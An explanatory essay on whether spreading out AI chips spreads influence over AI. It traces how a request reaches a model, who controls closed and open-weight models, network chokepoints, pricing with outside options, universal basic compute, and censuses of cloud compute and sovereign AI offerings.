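# Does spreading out AI hardware spread out influence over AI?

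## What stands between a chip and an answer from an AI model?

Chatbots, coding assistants and other artificial intelligence (AI) services run on specialised chips in large data centres. The industry calls these chips accelerators, and the best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. The computing power they supply is usually called compute. Governments, companies and activists have proposed sharing out compute so that power over AI spreads with it. But a chip cannot produce an answer without a trained model and several layers of software. The answer also depends on a chain of companies, more than one of which can refuse the user's request.

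### Training, weights and inference

A model is essentially a very long list of numbers. During training, computers pass large amounts of text, images or other data through the model and repeatedly adjust the numbers to improve its predictions. The finished numbers are called the model's weights. They fit in a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. Running the model to get an answer or an action is called inference.

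A single training run takes far more compute than a single inference, but people run popular models an enormous number of times. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) concluded that inference already took up most AI compute, citing an estimate that it made up 90% of the workload at Amazon's cloud business. That estimate dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to the exact split today. Someone with far too few chips to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) may still have enough to run one, if they can get the weights.

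Whether someone with chips can run a model themselves depends on whether its developer shares the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies, share the weights of their strongest models only with a few chosen partners. These models are closed, so everyone else can use them only as a service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Mistral Large 3 from the French company Mistral, whose licence permits almost any use. Microsoft runs Mistral Large 3 for customers on its cloud and also lets them export the weights and run the model elsewhere.

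Some arrangements fall in between, such as releasing weights only to approved researchers, but it is hard to stop a file from spreading. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, recall that Meta at first gave out the weights of its LLaMA model case by case, to prevent misuse. Within about a week someone had leaked them, and anyone could download them for free. Once thousands of strangers have copied a file, the developer has no way to recall it, as it could switch off a service.

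### The path of a request

Suppose a clerk at an insurance company asks a writing assistant to summarise a 1,500-word claim. The assistant is an application, and its maker may not own any models or chips. The application adds its own instructions to the clerk's text, such as to keep the summary formal, and sends both to an API, the interface through which a customer's software reaches a model that someone else runs. It also sends a key that identifies the paying customer.

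Software at the other end checks the key, the customer's usage limits and often the country of the account. It may also screen the text for forbidden uses. A request can fail at this point even when all the chips are working.

If the request passes, the system picks a data centre to handle it, which need not be near the address that the application contacted. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that in July 2026 European customers could reach Anthropic's Claude models through an address in Sweden on Foundry, the model catalogue of Microsoft's Azure cloud. The deployment type was "Global Standard", which meant that inference might take place in the United States. One Reddit user who worked with a large Dutch bank wrote that the bank had ruled out the models on Foundry for this reason. That account is anecdotal, but Microsoft's own documentation describes the routing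 rule.

In the data centre, serving software cuts the text into tokens, pieces of about three-quarters of an English word, so the claim's 1,500 words become roughly 2,000 tokens. The software groups the request with others that arrived at about the same time and passes them to accelerators that already hold the model's weights in memory. The accelerators combine the tokens with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to produce a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the summary is complete.

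The answer travels back along the same route as the request, and a meter records the tokens. InfoQ reported that Claude Sonnet 5's introductory price in the summer of 2026 was $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At that price, reading the clerk's 2,000 tokens cost 0.4 cents, and writing a 300-word summary, about 400 tokens, cost another 0.4 cents.

A different company may stand behind each part of this path:

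| Role | What it contributes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Designs and sells the accelerators | Nvidia |
| Data-centre owner | Land, building, power and cooling | Start Campus in Portugal |
| Chip owner | Buys the accelerators and rents them out | Nscale, Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
| Cloud company | Customer accounts, billing, often the API and serving software | Microsoft, Amazon, Google |
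| Model developer | The weights and the rules for their use | OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral |
| Host | Runs models for customers, often open-weight ones it did not develop | Microsoft, for Mistral Large 3 |
| Application maker | The product that the user sees | The maker of the writing assistant |

Some companies appear in several rows. Google designs chips, owns data centres, trains models and sells applications. Others rent most of what they need. Anthropic's compute came from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's SpaceX until 2026, according to the trade publication Capacity. In June 2026 two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, put together a $35 billion chip-backed financing vehicle for Anthropic. The British company Fluidstack was to deploy the first gigawatt.

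The inference layer consists of the companies and systems that run models for users and set access, price and terms. Owning the hardware does not always mean controlling this layer. When a customer uses an OpenAI model on Azure, Microsoft operates the inference. When a customer uses Claude through Foundry, Microsoft still bills the customer, but Anthropic operates the inference, and its staff may review text that automatic safeguards have flagged. Microsoft is among the world's largest owners of AI hardware, but it cannot decide which of its own cloud customers get to use one restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. It tells them that access is "granted solely at Anthropic's discretion".

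### One data centre, three countries

At a data centre in the Portuguese port of Sines, the roles are split among three companies. Start Campus, a Portuguese company, built and operates the site. The chips belong to Nscale, a British firm. Laxmidas (2026) reported in *Start Campus in Sines to add 66,000 AI chips for Microsoft* that Microsoft uses the capacity to serve its customers. According to The Next Web, Nscale buys and installs the chips and manages the facility, while Microsoft handles the software and the customers.

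The site is already operating. Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* (2026) uses satellite images and company statements to estimate its capacity at the equivalent of 32,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip analysts use as a yardstick, and its capital cost at $1.3 billion. Nscale (2026) has announced a much larger expansion at Sines, with more than 66,000 newer Nvidia chips for Microsoft starting in late 2027.

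Epoch AI lists Microsoft as the user of the Sines site and does not name the models that run there. Microsoft sells OpenAI's closed models from European regions of its cloud; it lists GPT-5.5, for example, in Sweden and Poland. The building at Sines is in Portugal and its chips are British-owned, but if it runs one of these closed models, companies in the United States decide whether the model stays available. Portugal can tax the building, regulate it or cut off its electricity, but none of that would give a Portuguese ministry or university the right to use the model.

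In a newer deal, the developer itself is the tenant. Wang (2026), in *OpenAI taps Firmus for Malaysia data center capacity*, reports that OpenAI has signed a multi-year agreement with Firmus, an Australian company, for dedicated capacity at two sites in Malaysia. The contract had been signed as of September 2026, but it does not show that any machines were running by then.

Developers do withdraw models. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic suspended both models for all users because, it later explained, it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. When the government lifted the controls on June 30, Anthropic still had to re-enable access on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft,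 even though those companies had kept their chips throughout. Mistral, by contrast, could not have removed Mistral Large 3 from machines that already had a copy.

### Four meanings of influence

People who hope that shared hardware will mean shared influence over AI can have quite different things in mind:

- being able to use a strong model at all;
- setting the terms on which others use it, including the price, the list of eligible countries and the power to cut someone off;
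- shaping how the model behaves, both in its training and in the tasks that people give it;
- collecting the income.

A plan to spread hardware could succeed on one of these and fail on the next, so each needs its own answer.

Use may not require local hardware. Microsoft offered several Claude models in every country on its standard list except Belarus and Russia, but customers could deploy them only from cloud regions in the eastern United States and Sweden. A company in a country with no AI data centre could therefore still be a customer. Hardware shortages still limit use. Some customers quoted by InfoQ had to apply for Claude capacity on a form and hope for approval, even though Microsoft and Anthropic had just announced that the models were generally available on Foundry. More chips would presumably have helped them.

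A company can also own the machines and still lose money. Nscale lost $1.02 billion in six months, although it held contracts worth $103.4 billion that tied it to Microsoft and Anthropic (Rijo, 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*). It had not yet secured the money for the $44.6 billion of construction that Anthropic's contract required. A company that buys chips before it can rent them out will often lose money at first, so the loss does not prove that chip owners earn little in the long run. But Nscale's future as a hardware owner depends heavily on two customers from the inference layer.

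Seger and colleagues found a similar fourfold division in what AI companies mean by "democratising AI". Companies use the term for widening the use of AI, participation in its development, the sharing of its profits, or influence over its governance, meaning decisions about how people use, build and share it. Seger and colleagues describe better access to compute as a way to widen development. They discuss taxes and donations for sharing profits, and measures such as legislation and citizens' assemblies for widening influence over governance. They also warn that these aims can conflict. If the public wants restrictions on a dangerous model, following its wishes means fewer people can use or modify the model. In such cases they put governance first, because they argue that wider access is good only if the people it affects would want it.

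The third meaning, shaping behaviour, is harder to assign to anyone because developers and users both do it. *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* (Barnett, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of concentration. Development is concentrated if a few organisations build the leading models. Service provision is concentrated if a few companies run models for everyone else. The first can happen without the second, since a single developer could license its model to hundreds of hosts. Control over the services is concentrated if a few people decide what the systems do. Barnett judged in October 2024 that development was becoming concentrated and service provision was consolidating, but that control was more diffuse because a great many users were deciding what to do with the models.

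A reader objected that development, provision and control form a chain. Whoever dominates either of the first two can cut others off, so control cannot stay diffuse for long unless development and provision are diffuse too. Barnett replied that paying users direct much of what a rented model does, because they choose its tasks and inputs and how it is fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose). He compared this with renting a server from Amazon. Amazon has the final say over the machine, but it gives customers wide freedom because it depends on their money and could not use all its servers itself. Contracts and law could protect users further, much as they protect bank account holders.

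The comparison to rented servers fits open-weight models better than closed ones. A rented server comes mostly empty, and the customer chooses the software. A closed model comes with its developer's training and refusals, which the developer can change. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, complains that Anthropic changed a model's behavior without telling users and reversed course only after researchers protested. He tells the episode as a critic of concentrated power, but the reversal also fits Barnett's view that providers need to keep their customers.

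A company that depends on revenue from its customers has good reason not to lock them out. That protects customers less when a government orders the lockout, as one did in June 2026. Barnett had allowed for something like this, writing that a state able to nationalise AI by law might turn out to have held the real control all along.

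## Why might spreading out hardware leave influence concentrated?

People who want to spread influence over AI have practical reasons to begin with hardware. Sastry and colleagues compared the technical inputs to an AI model (data, algorithms and compute) and judged compute the easiest to govern. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, so people can copy them at almost no cost without taking anything from anyone else. Chips are physical objects, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another, so sharing out chips transfers computing capacity from some people to others.

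The case for governing AI through compute rests on four properties. Large AI projects need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so they are hard to hide. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Officials can count chips and measure what they do. And only a few firms design the chips, fabricate them or build the lithography machines that print their circuits, so a rule aimed at those firms reaches almost everyone. These properties let a government see who is building large systems, influence who gets the means to build them, and enforce rules.

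Among other measures, Sastry and colleagues discuss redistributing AI development and deployment across and within countries, though not all of them endorse it. They warn that careless compute policies could centralise power. They also write that compute alone does not determine what AI can do.

### The argument, premise by premise

The common objection to spreading hardware accepts most of this and adds a few steps:

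1. Hardware is useful only with a model to run on it.
2. The best models are closed.
3. The developer of a closed model decides who may use it and on what terms.
4. So a new owner of chips gains no say over the best models.

Running AI takes a model as well as hardware. An owner without a model can rent the chips to someone who has one, but this brings income and no automatic right to use the tenant's model. The owner can also train a model from scratch, but training a frontier model takes far more chips than most new owners would have.

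The strongest models of OpenAI and Anthropic are closed, but how much that matters depends on the job. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of proposals that the company calls exploratory, says that taking part in the AI economy should depend on access to useful and affordable AI rather than to the most powerful models, some of which "may need to be controlled for safety" (quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*). That position is convenient for OpenAI, which decides who gets some of those models, but it is reasonable for a clerk who needs a claim summarised. It is less reasonable for a bank, because a weaker model may not be enough to defend its software against attackers with a better one. In Cheeky Pint's interview *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said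 he expected models to find many more serious flaws in existing software.

Developers decide who may use a closed model, though a government can overrule them, as the American government did in June 2026. Altman has suggested handing part of the decision to a new body. Wright (2026) reports in *America First* that Altman called for an international forum, led by the United States, that would make AI available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Under that plan, a country would get access by joining and complying, and owning chips would not entitle it to access.

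The conclusion does not quite follow from the premises. The argument also depends on developers being able to do without the new owner's hardware, since a developer short of chips may offer better access to its models to an owner who has some. And people with no say over the best models may still have some influence over AI. For example, someone who can run a good open-weight model may get a better deal on a closed one, even with no say in how its developer runs it.

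### Hubs and chokepoints

Political scientists have studied a similar pattern in finance and communications. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, including some that might have no presence in the United States. These penalties had force largely because much of the world's finance runs through networks in which the United States is central. Farrell and Newman (2019) call this "weaponized interdependence" and attribute it to the structure of networks.

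A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. Farrell and Newman argue that global economic networks tend to grow hubs, nodes with far more ties than the rest. Newcomers connect to whoever is already well connected. Many services become more useful as more people join them, and firms at the centre learn more from the traffic. Businesses build hubs for efficiency and profit, usually without considering foreign policy. A state with legal authority over a hub can then collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

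A state needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the order. Farrell and Newman compare two cases. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could require the hubs to hand over information and to exclude other countries. In internet communications, American institutions let the United States demand information from the hubs but not order them to cut off other countries.

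Farrell and Newman write about how states use weaponized interdependence, but Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it more broadly, so that any "actor" can exploit its position in a network. A company that runs a closed model fits this definition because every request passes through its systems, where the company can inspect or refuse it. A chip maker has less control over its past customers. It can refuse their next order, but the chips it has already delivered keep working. That could change if rules were enforced remotely through the hardware itself, which Sastry and colleagues list among the measures that governments might explore. One authority could then control chips in a hundred countries.

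The comparison with finance has limits. A company can switch AI models without persuading anyone else to follow, whereas someone who leaves Facebook loses touch with the people who stay. Farrell and Newman also exempt commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure. An open-weight model that many hosts offer comes fairly close to meeting that description.

Competition between closed models protects customers from any one company more than it protects them from a government. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whom Farrell and Newman argue against, expected global networks to have several hubs, which would limit the power of each. The closed-model market has several hubs, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American, so one government has legal authority over all three.

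### What an alternative does to the price

An invented example shows when hardware helps a buyer. Suppose a job is worth $100 to a company if a closed model does it, and $80 if an open-weight model does it, because the work is worse. If the company runs the open-weight model itself, it spends $10 and comes out $70 ahead. That $70 is its outside option, the best it can do if it refuses the closed provider's terms.

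The company will buy from the closed provider only if that leaves it at least as well off as running an open-weight model itself, which would gain it $70. The closed model's work is worth $100 to the company, so the provider can charge at most $30. That is the $20 difference in quality plus the $10 the company saves by not running a model. If there is no good open-weight model, or nowhere to run one, the company's only alternative is to leave the job undone, and the provider can charge up to $100.

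Now suppose the company already uses the closed model, and switching to the open-weight one would cost $5 in testing and rewriting software. Its outside option falls to $65 and the ceiling rises to $35. The table shows the four combinations of whether the company has hardware and whether a good open-weight model exists. The last row adds a company with no hardware that can rent from competing hosts, each charging $12 for the job.

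| The buyer's situation | Outside option | Highest price for the closed model | With a $5 switching cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has hardware; a good open-weight model exists | $70 | $30 | $35 |
| Has hardware; no good open-weight model | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| No hardware to own or rent; a good open-weight model exists | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Neither | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| No hardware of its own; competing hosts run the open-weight model | $68 | $32 | $37 |

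As the objection predicts, hardware does not change the ceiling without a good model. With a good open-weight model, it lowers the ceiling by $70, which supports the claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that open weights move power to the owners of compute. But the buyer does not have to own the hardware, because buying its own machines would lower the ceiling by only $2 more than renting from competing hosts.

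Owning chips matters more when there are few hosts to rent from. If a single host charged $60 for the job, the buyer would gain only $20 by renting, so the closed provider could charge up to $80. Spreading chips among many independent hosts could therefore help buyers who own none, while giving the same number of chips to one national champion might not.

Buyers may also pay less than the ceiling. If a rival sold an equally good closed model for $20, nobody would pay more than $20, whoever owned the chips. Competition between closed developers can therefore make AI cheap without any spread of hardware, but every buyer would still need some developer's permission.

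### What the price leaves out

Suppose the closed provider charges everyone $25, well under the ceiling, so each buyer gains $75 per job. Then it cuts off two customers. The first has hardware and an open-weight model, so it spends $5 on switching and gains $65 on the next job, $10 less than before. The second has no alternative and loses the whole $75. Because both paid the same price, you couldn't tell from their bills how much more the second had to lose. The comparison slightly overstates the first customer's advantage because it leaves out the cost of keeping idle machines ready for an emergency.

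Usage rules work in a similar way. If the provider forbids a certain kind of job, the closed model is worth nothing for that job. A buyer with its own machines can still use an open-weight model for it, within the law and the model's licence.

A customer that runs an open model on its own hardware can also train that model further, or keep the same version for years. This lets the customer leave a closed model, but it does not change how the closed model works for everyone who stays. If a government worries about how popular chatbots answer its citizens' questions before an election, buying a cluster of chips will not change those answers. The government would also have to persuade people to use the model it runs on those chips.

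### Universal basic compute

Sam Altman has suggested giving individuals a share of compute. Altman (2021), in *Moore's Law for Everything*, had proposed taxing companies and land and distributing some of the wealth. On the All-In podcast in May 2024, he wondered whether "universal basic compute" might suit the future better than a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. In the transcript in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, he imagines everybody getting a slice of the compute of GPT-7, a future OpenAI model. They could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research, and they would "own part of" the productivity. TechSpot noted that he did not go into detail.

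The most natural reading is that the slice is a credit for a service OpenAI runs. OpenAI could then change nearly everything that makes the slice valuable. If the slice were one million tokens a month and OpenAI switched to a model that used ten times as many tokens per answer, the recipient would get a tenth as many answers. Resale would also depend on OpenAI, because a buyer could not use the tokens if OpenAI had blocked their account. Of the four meanings of influence, the slice would give the recipient use and perhaps some income, but no power over the terms or the model's behaviour.

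Legally owning actual chips would give people more influence, since they could switch the chips to running an open-weight model. But one person's share would be far too small to run a large model, so people would have to pool their shares and trust someone to manage the pool.

By spring 2026 Altman had widened the idea beyond compute. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, quotes him as favouring "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". Equities are shares in companies, a different kind of claim from one on compute. That June he met Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted the public to own 50% of AI companies such as OpenAI. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, report that Altman supported public equity but not at that level. A stake below 50% would bring the public income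 but would normally leave control with the other shareholders.

Weeks objects that people who depend on a company's compute are its customers, whereas people who receive a public payment are citizens who can vote to change the programme. She contrasts the compute proposals with Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which is worth about $2 trillion and owns about 1.5% of every listed company. Norway's parliament sets the fund's mandate, and no company can take away the public's claim by rewriting its terms of service. Weeks also argues that nobody can pay rent with compute. Altman's 2024 version would partly solve this problem by letting people sell their slices, though they could do so only as long as the company allowed it.

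A law could make a slice of compute more secure. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman expects intelligence to be sold as a utility, like water or electricity. In many countries, water companies must by law serve every household, and a regulator limits their prices. Similar rules could fix what a slice buys, guarantee the right to resell it and let recipients go to court. The law would then protect recipients wherever the chips were.

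In August 2026, Altman warned that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*. Yet he wants the hardware pooled. Holwerda (2026), in *Sam Altman wants to take your RAM*, quotes his complaint that scarce memory chips sit in home computers "being used 5% of the time" when they could be busy in the cloud. Pooling makes economic sense because a shared machine can serve many people who would each leave their own idle. Farrell and Newman use the same logic to explain why hubs grow. People centralise a system because it is efficient, and whoever controls the centre gains power over the rest.

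### If answers cost more to produce

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) describes how the market for models might spread out by itself. He explains that AI companies, like software firms, have paid a great deal to develop a product and little to serve each extra customer. A firm with many customers can spread the development cost across them and undercut smaller rivals, so only a few firms survive. But developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each request. If the growth in spending goes to this extra computation, Ord argues, each customer becomes more expensive to serve, and there may be "more room for smaller players".

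For example, suppose two firms each spend $1 billion on training and $10 a year per customer on inference. The large firm has 100 million customers and the small one has 10 million. If better models require ten times the training, the large firm's total cost is $110 per customer and the small firm's is $1,010. If they require ten times the inference instead, the large firm's cost is still $110 per customer, but the small firm's is only $200. The small firm is still at a disadvantage, but it might survive by serving some customers better.

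Ord presents this as one scenario among several. Developers can also use long computation during training, for example to generate better training data or to teach a new model to reach the same answers more quickly. That directs the money back into development, where size helps most. The cost of use appears to have become important. Morales (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits AI token costs*, reports that Altman called it "a huge issue". However, high bills alone do not show that smaller firms are gaining customers.

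The same shift has mixed effects for owners of hardware. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, so chips become scarcer and more valuable. Companies can also spread inference across many sites more easily than training, which makes smaller data centres more useful. But Ord points out that open-weight models become less attractive when their users must pay for long computation on every request. In the earlier example, if the cost of running the open-weight model rose from $10 to $50, the buyer would gain only $30 from using it, and the closed provider could charge up to $70.

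A hardware owner might also use extra inference to make an open-weight model stronger. Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times the inference improves a model about as much as five times the training compute. An owner with spare chips could therefore make up for some of a weaker model's training, mainly on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked. Ord warns against relying too heavily on the formula, because the gain varies by task and the extra computation moves from training to each use of the model. Many of the techniques available when he wrote also stopped helping beyond a certain point, though developers were quickly finding better ones.

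## How widely is AI hardware spread, and who controls it?

A country can host AI chips without owning them, and even if it owns them, it may be unable to replace them. Maps of AI hardware therefore differ depending on whether they show the chips' location, owner or supplier. All are rough, because cloud companies keep the number of chips at each site confidential.

### Counting cloud regions

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins got around the secrecy in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024) by recording what any customer can see. Customers of a public cloud, a commercial service that rents computing power to anyone who pays, have to choose a region, which is a group of connected data centres usually named after a nearby city. In October 2023 the researchers listed every region of three American companies (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent), and noted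 which of five Nvidia chips a customer could rent in each.

They found 187 regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the chips. China had 27 of them and the United States 22, together almost as many as the 52 in the rest of the world. American regions had much newer hardware, though. Nine regions offered the H100, then Nvidia's best chip, eight of them in the United States and one in the Netherlands. Most Chinese regions relied on the V100, a chip from 2017, partly because American export controls barred sales of anything much better.

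Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted countries into three groups. "Compute North" countries host chips suited to training models, "Compute South" countries host chips more useful for inference, and "Compute Desert" countries host no public-cloud AI compute. The published table is consistent with a dividing line between North and South at the A100, Nvidia's flagship chip of 2020, which puts 17 countries in the North and 13 in the South.

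The labels North, South and Desert do not follow wealth or latitude. India is in the North, while Switzerland is in the South, as is Taiwan, whose factories make most of Nvidia's chips. Norway, Spain and the United Arab Emirates counted as Deserts because their cloud regions had no GPUs.

This kind of count gives a region with a few dozen chips the same weight as one with tens of thousands. The researchers interviewed ten experts, who generally agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere. If so, the count understates how concentrated the chips were. The census also left out custom accelerators such as Google's.

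The census of public clouds also left out two classes of hardware, national supercomputers and private clusters. National supercomputers are spread more evenly, with 32% of the machines on the TOP500 list in China, 25% in the United States and 21% in the European Union, but most were not designed for training AI models. Private clusters, which companies build for themselves or rent to a single tenant, have trained important models, including Meta's first two Llama models. OpenAI's dedicated capacity in Malaysia would not appear in such a census because the public cannot rent it. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* defends the focus on public clouds on the grounds that small firms, universities and public agencies can use them, and that operators of private clusters rarely publish data.

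### Three levels of control

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, added three European providers, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud, to the census, which then covered nine providers with about 70% of the global market. They also divided compute sovereignty, a country's control over the AI hardware it relies on, into three levels: how much AI compute the country has on its territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips.

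ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* puts the new count at 225 regions, 132 of them with accelerators. Those 132 were in 33 countries, though other accounts of the study give 32 or 34. The hardware could support training in 24 of those countries and only inference in the other nine. The United States hosted 26 of the regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa.

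The first census also found GPUs in Argentina, Chile and Peru. Either the researchers changed what counted as AI hardware or the providers retired some old chips, so the two censuses do not show a trend.

Ownership is far more concentrated than location. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* reports that American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. The United States hosted only 26 regions, so American companies must have run at least 61 abroad. European companies ran only six in all, so non-European companies ran at least 21 of the European Union's 27.

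Only the United States and China have domestic suppliers of accelerators, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which puts the American share of the world's accelerators above 95%. That percentage is best read as approximate, because the paper is a census of regions and does not count chips.

| Level | What a country needs to pass | Countries that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | A public-cloud region with accelerators | 33, of which 24 can support training |
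| Owner | Such a region at home, run by a domestic company | The United States, China and a handful of European countries |
| Chip supplier | A domestic company that supplies accelerators | The United States and China |

If the test included manufacturing, even the United States would fail it. Nvidia designs its chips in America but has most of them made in Taiwan, and the most advanced factories need machines from ASML, a Dutch company.

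The drop at the owner level is partly due to the method. The nine providers included no Japanese, Korean or Indian company, so Japan could not have passed no matter what its own firms owned. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that smaller local clouds may add meaningfully to their home markets.

The levels also differ in how quickly a dependency can cause harm. A foreign owner can cut off its customers immediately, while losing a foreign chip supplier does damage over years, as the chips already delivered age or break. A country that fails only the third test is therefore in a much better position than one that fails the second.

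The consultancy Deloitte cites the same study as finding that American and Chinese companies manage 90% of all AI compute. But the study covered only nine public-cloud providers, so the figure excludes private clusters. Deloitte predicted that governments and companies would commit more than $100 billion to sovereign AI compute in 2026, and that the share managed from other countries would probably double from 10% to 20% by 2030. That would still leave American and Chinese companies managing about 80%.

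None of the three levels covers access to a model's weights.

### How a home state's law reaches abroad

Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted by territory because a government can enforce rules most easily on machines inside its borders. For example, it could require a data centre to check who its customers are before running their jobs. But under the nationality principle in international law, a state can also regulate its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. A data centre in Warsaw with an American operator may therefore be subject to both Polish and American rules.

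Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how often this happens. They collected public information on 775 operating and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. The projects were worth $360 billion in total. For each one, they looked for the operator, meaning the company that ran the site or provided cloud services from it. They used the money invested as a stand-in for computing capacity, since few projects publish their number of chips.

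American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value. Among projects described as being for AI, the American share was 27% by number and 56% by value. Counting data centres makes control look more dispersed than it is, because American companies tend to run the expensive ones. Companies from the host country (other than China) accounted for 11% of the total value and 19% of the AI value. Chinese companies accounted for 5% of the total value, which is probably an underestimate because China publishes little about its projects.

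Richardson and colleagues found no operator for 53% of the projects, which account for 36% of the value. The American share would be about three quarters if those projects resembled the rest, but they may not, because a deal with Microsoft or Amazon usually gets more press than a local one. The search method may also have favoured such deals, since the standard query for each country mentioned "partnerships with large companies". The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before many of the largest projects now under way. The 48% is a first estimate of how far American law might reach.

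The best-known law of this kind is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American law enforcement compel American companies to hand over data wherever they store it. In June 2025 Microsoft France told a French Senate hearing, under oath, that it could not guarantee that it would keep data from the American authorities. According to *Sovereign Compute*, a newsletter essay, this was true even of data stored in France under a product marketed there as sovereign.

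The testimony shows that choosing a French data centre did not let Microsoft's French customers rule out American authorities taking their data, though it does not show that any data had been taken. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect. Cutting a customer off, which they call the chokepoint effect, needs a different legal basis, such as sanctions or export controls.

A government can also have a legal claim over a data centre without controlling it. Richardson and colleagues point out that several governments can claim authority over the same data centre, and that the result depends on their enforcement powers, their agreements with each other and the company's cooperation. A host government can threaten an American operator with fines or seize its building, but the operator's home government can usually threaten much more of its business.

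### What "sovereign AI" products change

Governments worried about this kind of exposure to American companies can now buy products that promise to reduce it, mostly from those same companies. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) examined the main products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and OpenAI. They conclude that the products increase domestic control in some respects but often change the form of a country's dependence on these companies without ending it.

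| Product | What the country gains | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia "AI factory" run by a local telecoms company | A local operator; data and computing at home | Nvidia's chips and software; American export controls |
| American-run cloud with extra controls (Microsoft, Google, AWS) | Local storage; in some cases, encryption keys that the customer holds | An operator under American law |
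| Cloud run by a local partner with Google's or Microsoft's technology | A local operator and some protection from foreign demands for data | The American company's technology |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Separate infrastructure with staff resident in the EU | An American owner |
| Disconnected cloud on the customer's premises | Service that can continue if outside links fail | American technology, and in some cases possible remote "kill switches" |
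| OpenAI for Countries | Local access and adaptation; in some cases, a local data centre | OpenAI's closed models |

Nvidia sells a complete, pre-designed data centre that a buyer can have working in as little as 90 days. Meinhardt and colleagues found such projects in 25 countries by June 2026, often operated by the national telecoms company. In Ecuador, for example, the telecoms firm Telconet runs one for uses such as urban safety. If the US government wanted data from it, there would be no American operator it could order to hand the data over. But switching to another company's chips would mean rewriting a lot of code, and export controls on Nvidia's chips considerably delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the American think tank CNAS, found that Nvidia supplied the GPUs for 45% of the sovereign AI infrastructure projects it tracked.

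Microsoft, Google and AWS offer weaker and stronger forms of separation. In the weakest, the American company still owns and runs the cloud but adds technical controls. Microsoft, for instance, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud so that it cannot read their stored data. But encryption cannot keep a service running if the company has to switch it off. Microsoft and AWS have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues read such promises as an admission that American law still applies.

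In a stronger form, a local company runs the cloud. In France, S3NS, which belongs mostly to the French defence group Thales, runs a cloud on Google's technology, while Bleu, a venture of French telecoms and IT companies, uses Microsoft's. These arrangements address the nationality principle directly because the operators are French. AWS instead owns its European Sovereign Cloud through German subsidiaries, which gives weaker legal protection than the French ventures do, even though the staff and machines are in Europe.

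OpenAI's programme for governments, OpenAI for Countries, adapts the company's closed models to local languages and needs, and sometimes adds a data centre, but it does not aim to help countries own their models. Of the 18 initiatives that Meinhardt and colleagues found in June 2026, about half involved Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and six were purely about education. A partner country cannot inspect or modify the underlying model. It also cannot count on getting a data centre, since OpenAI alone decided to shelve its Stargate project in the United Kingdom.

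Some of these remaining dependencies are more serious than others. If Nvidia stopped dealing with Ecuador, Telconet's machines should go on running any open-weight model already installed on them, though spare parts would become a problem. Nvidia itself publishes a family of such models, called Nemotron. If OpenAI stopped dealing with a partner country, the service would end, even if the data centre were in that country. So an Nvidia AI factory can give its owner lasting use of a model, provided somebody keeps releasing good weights.

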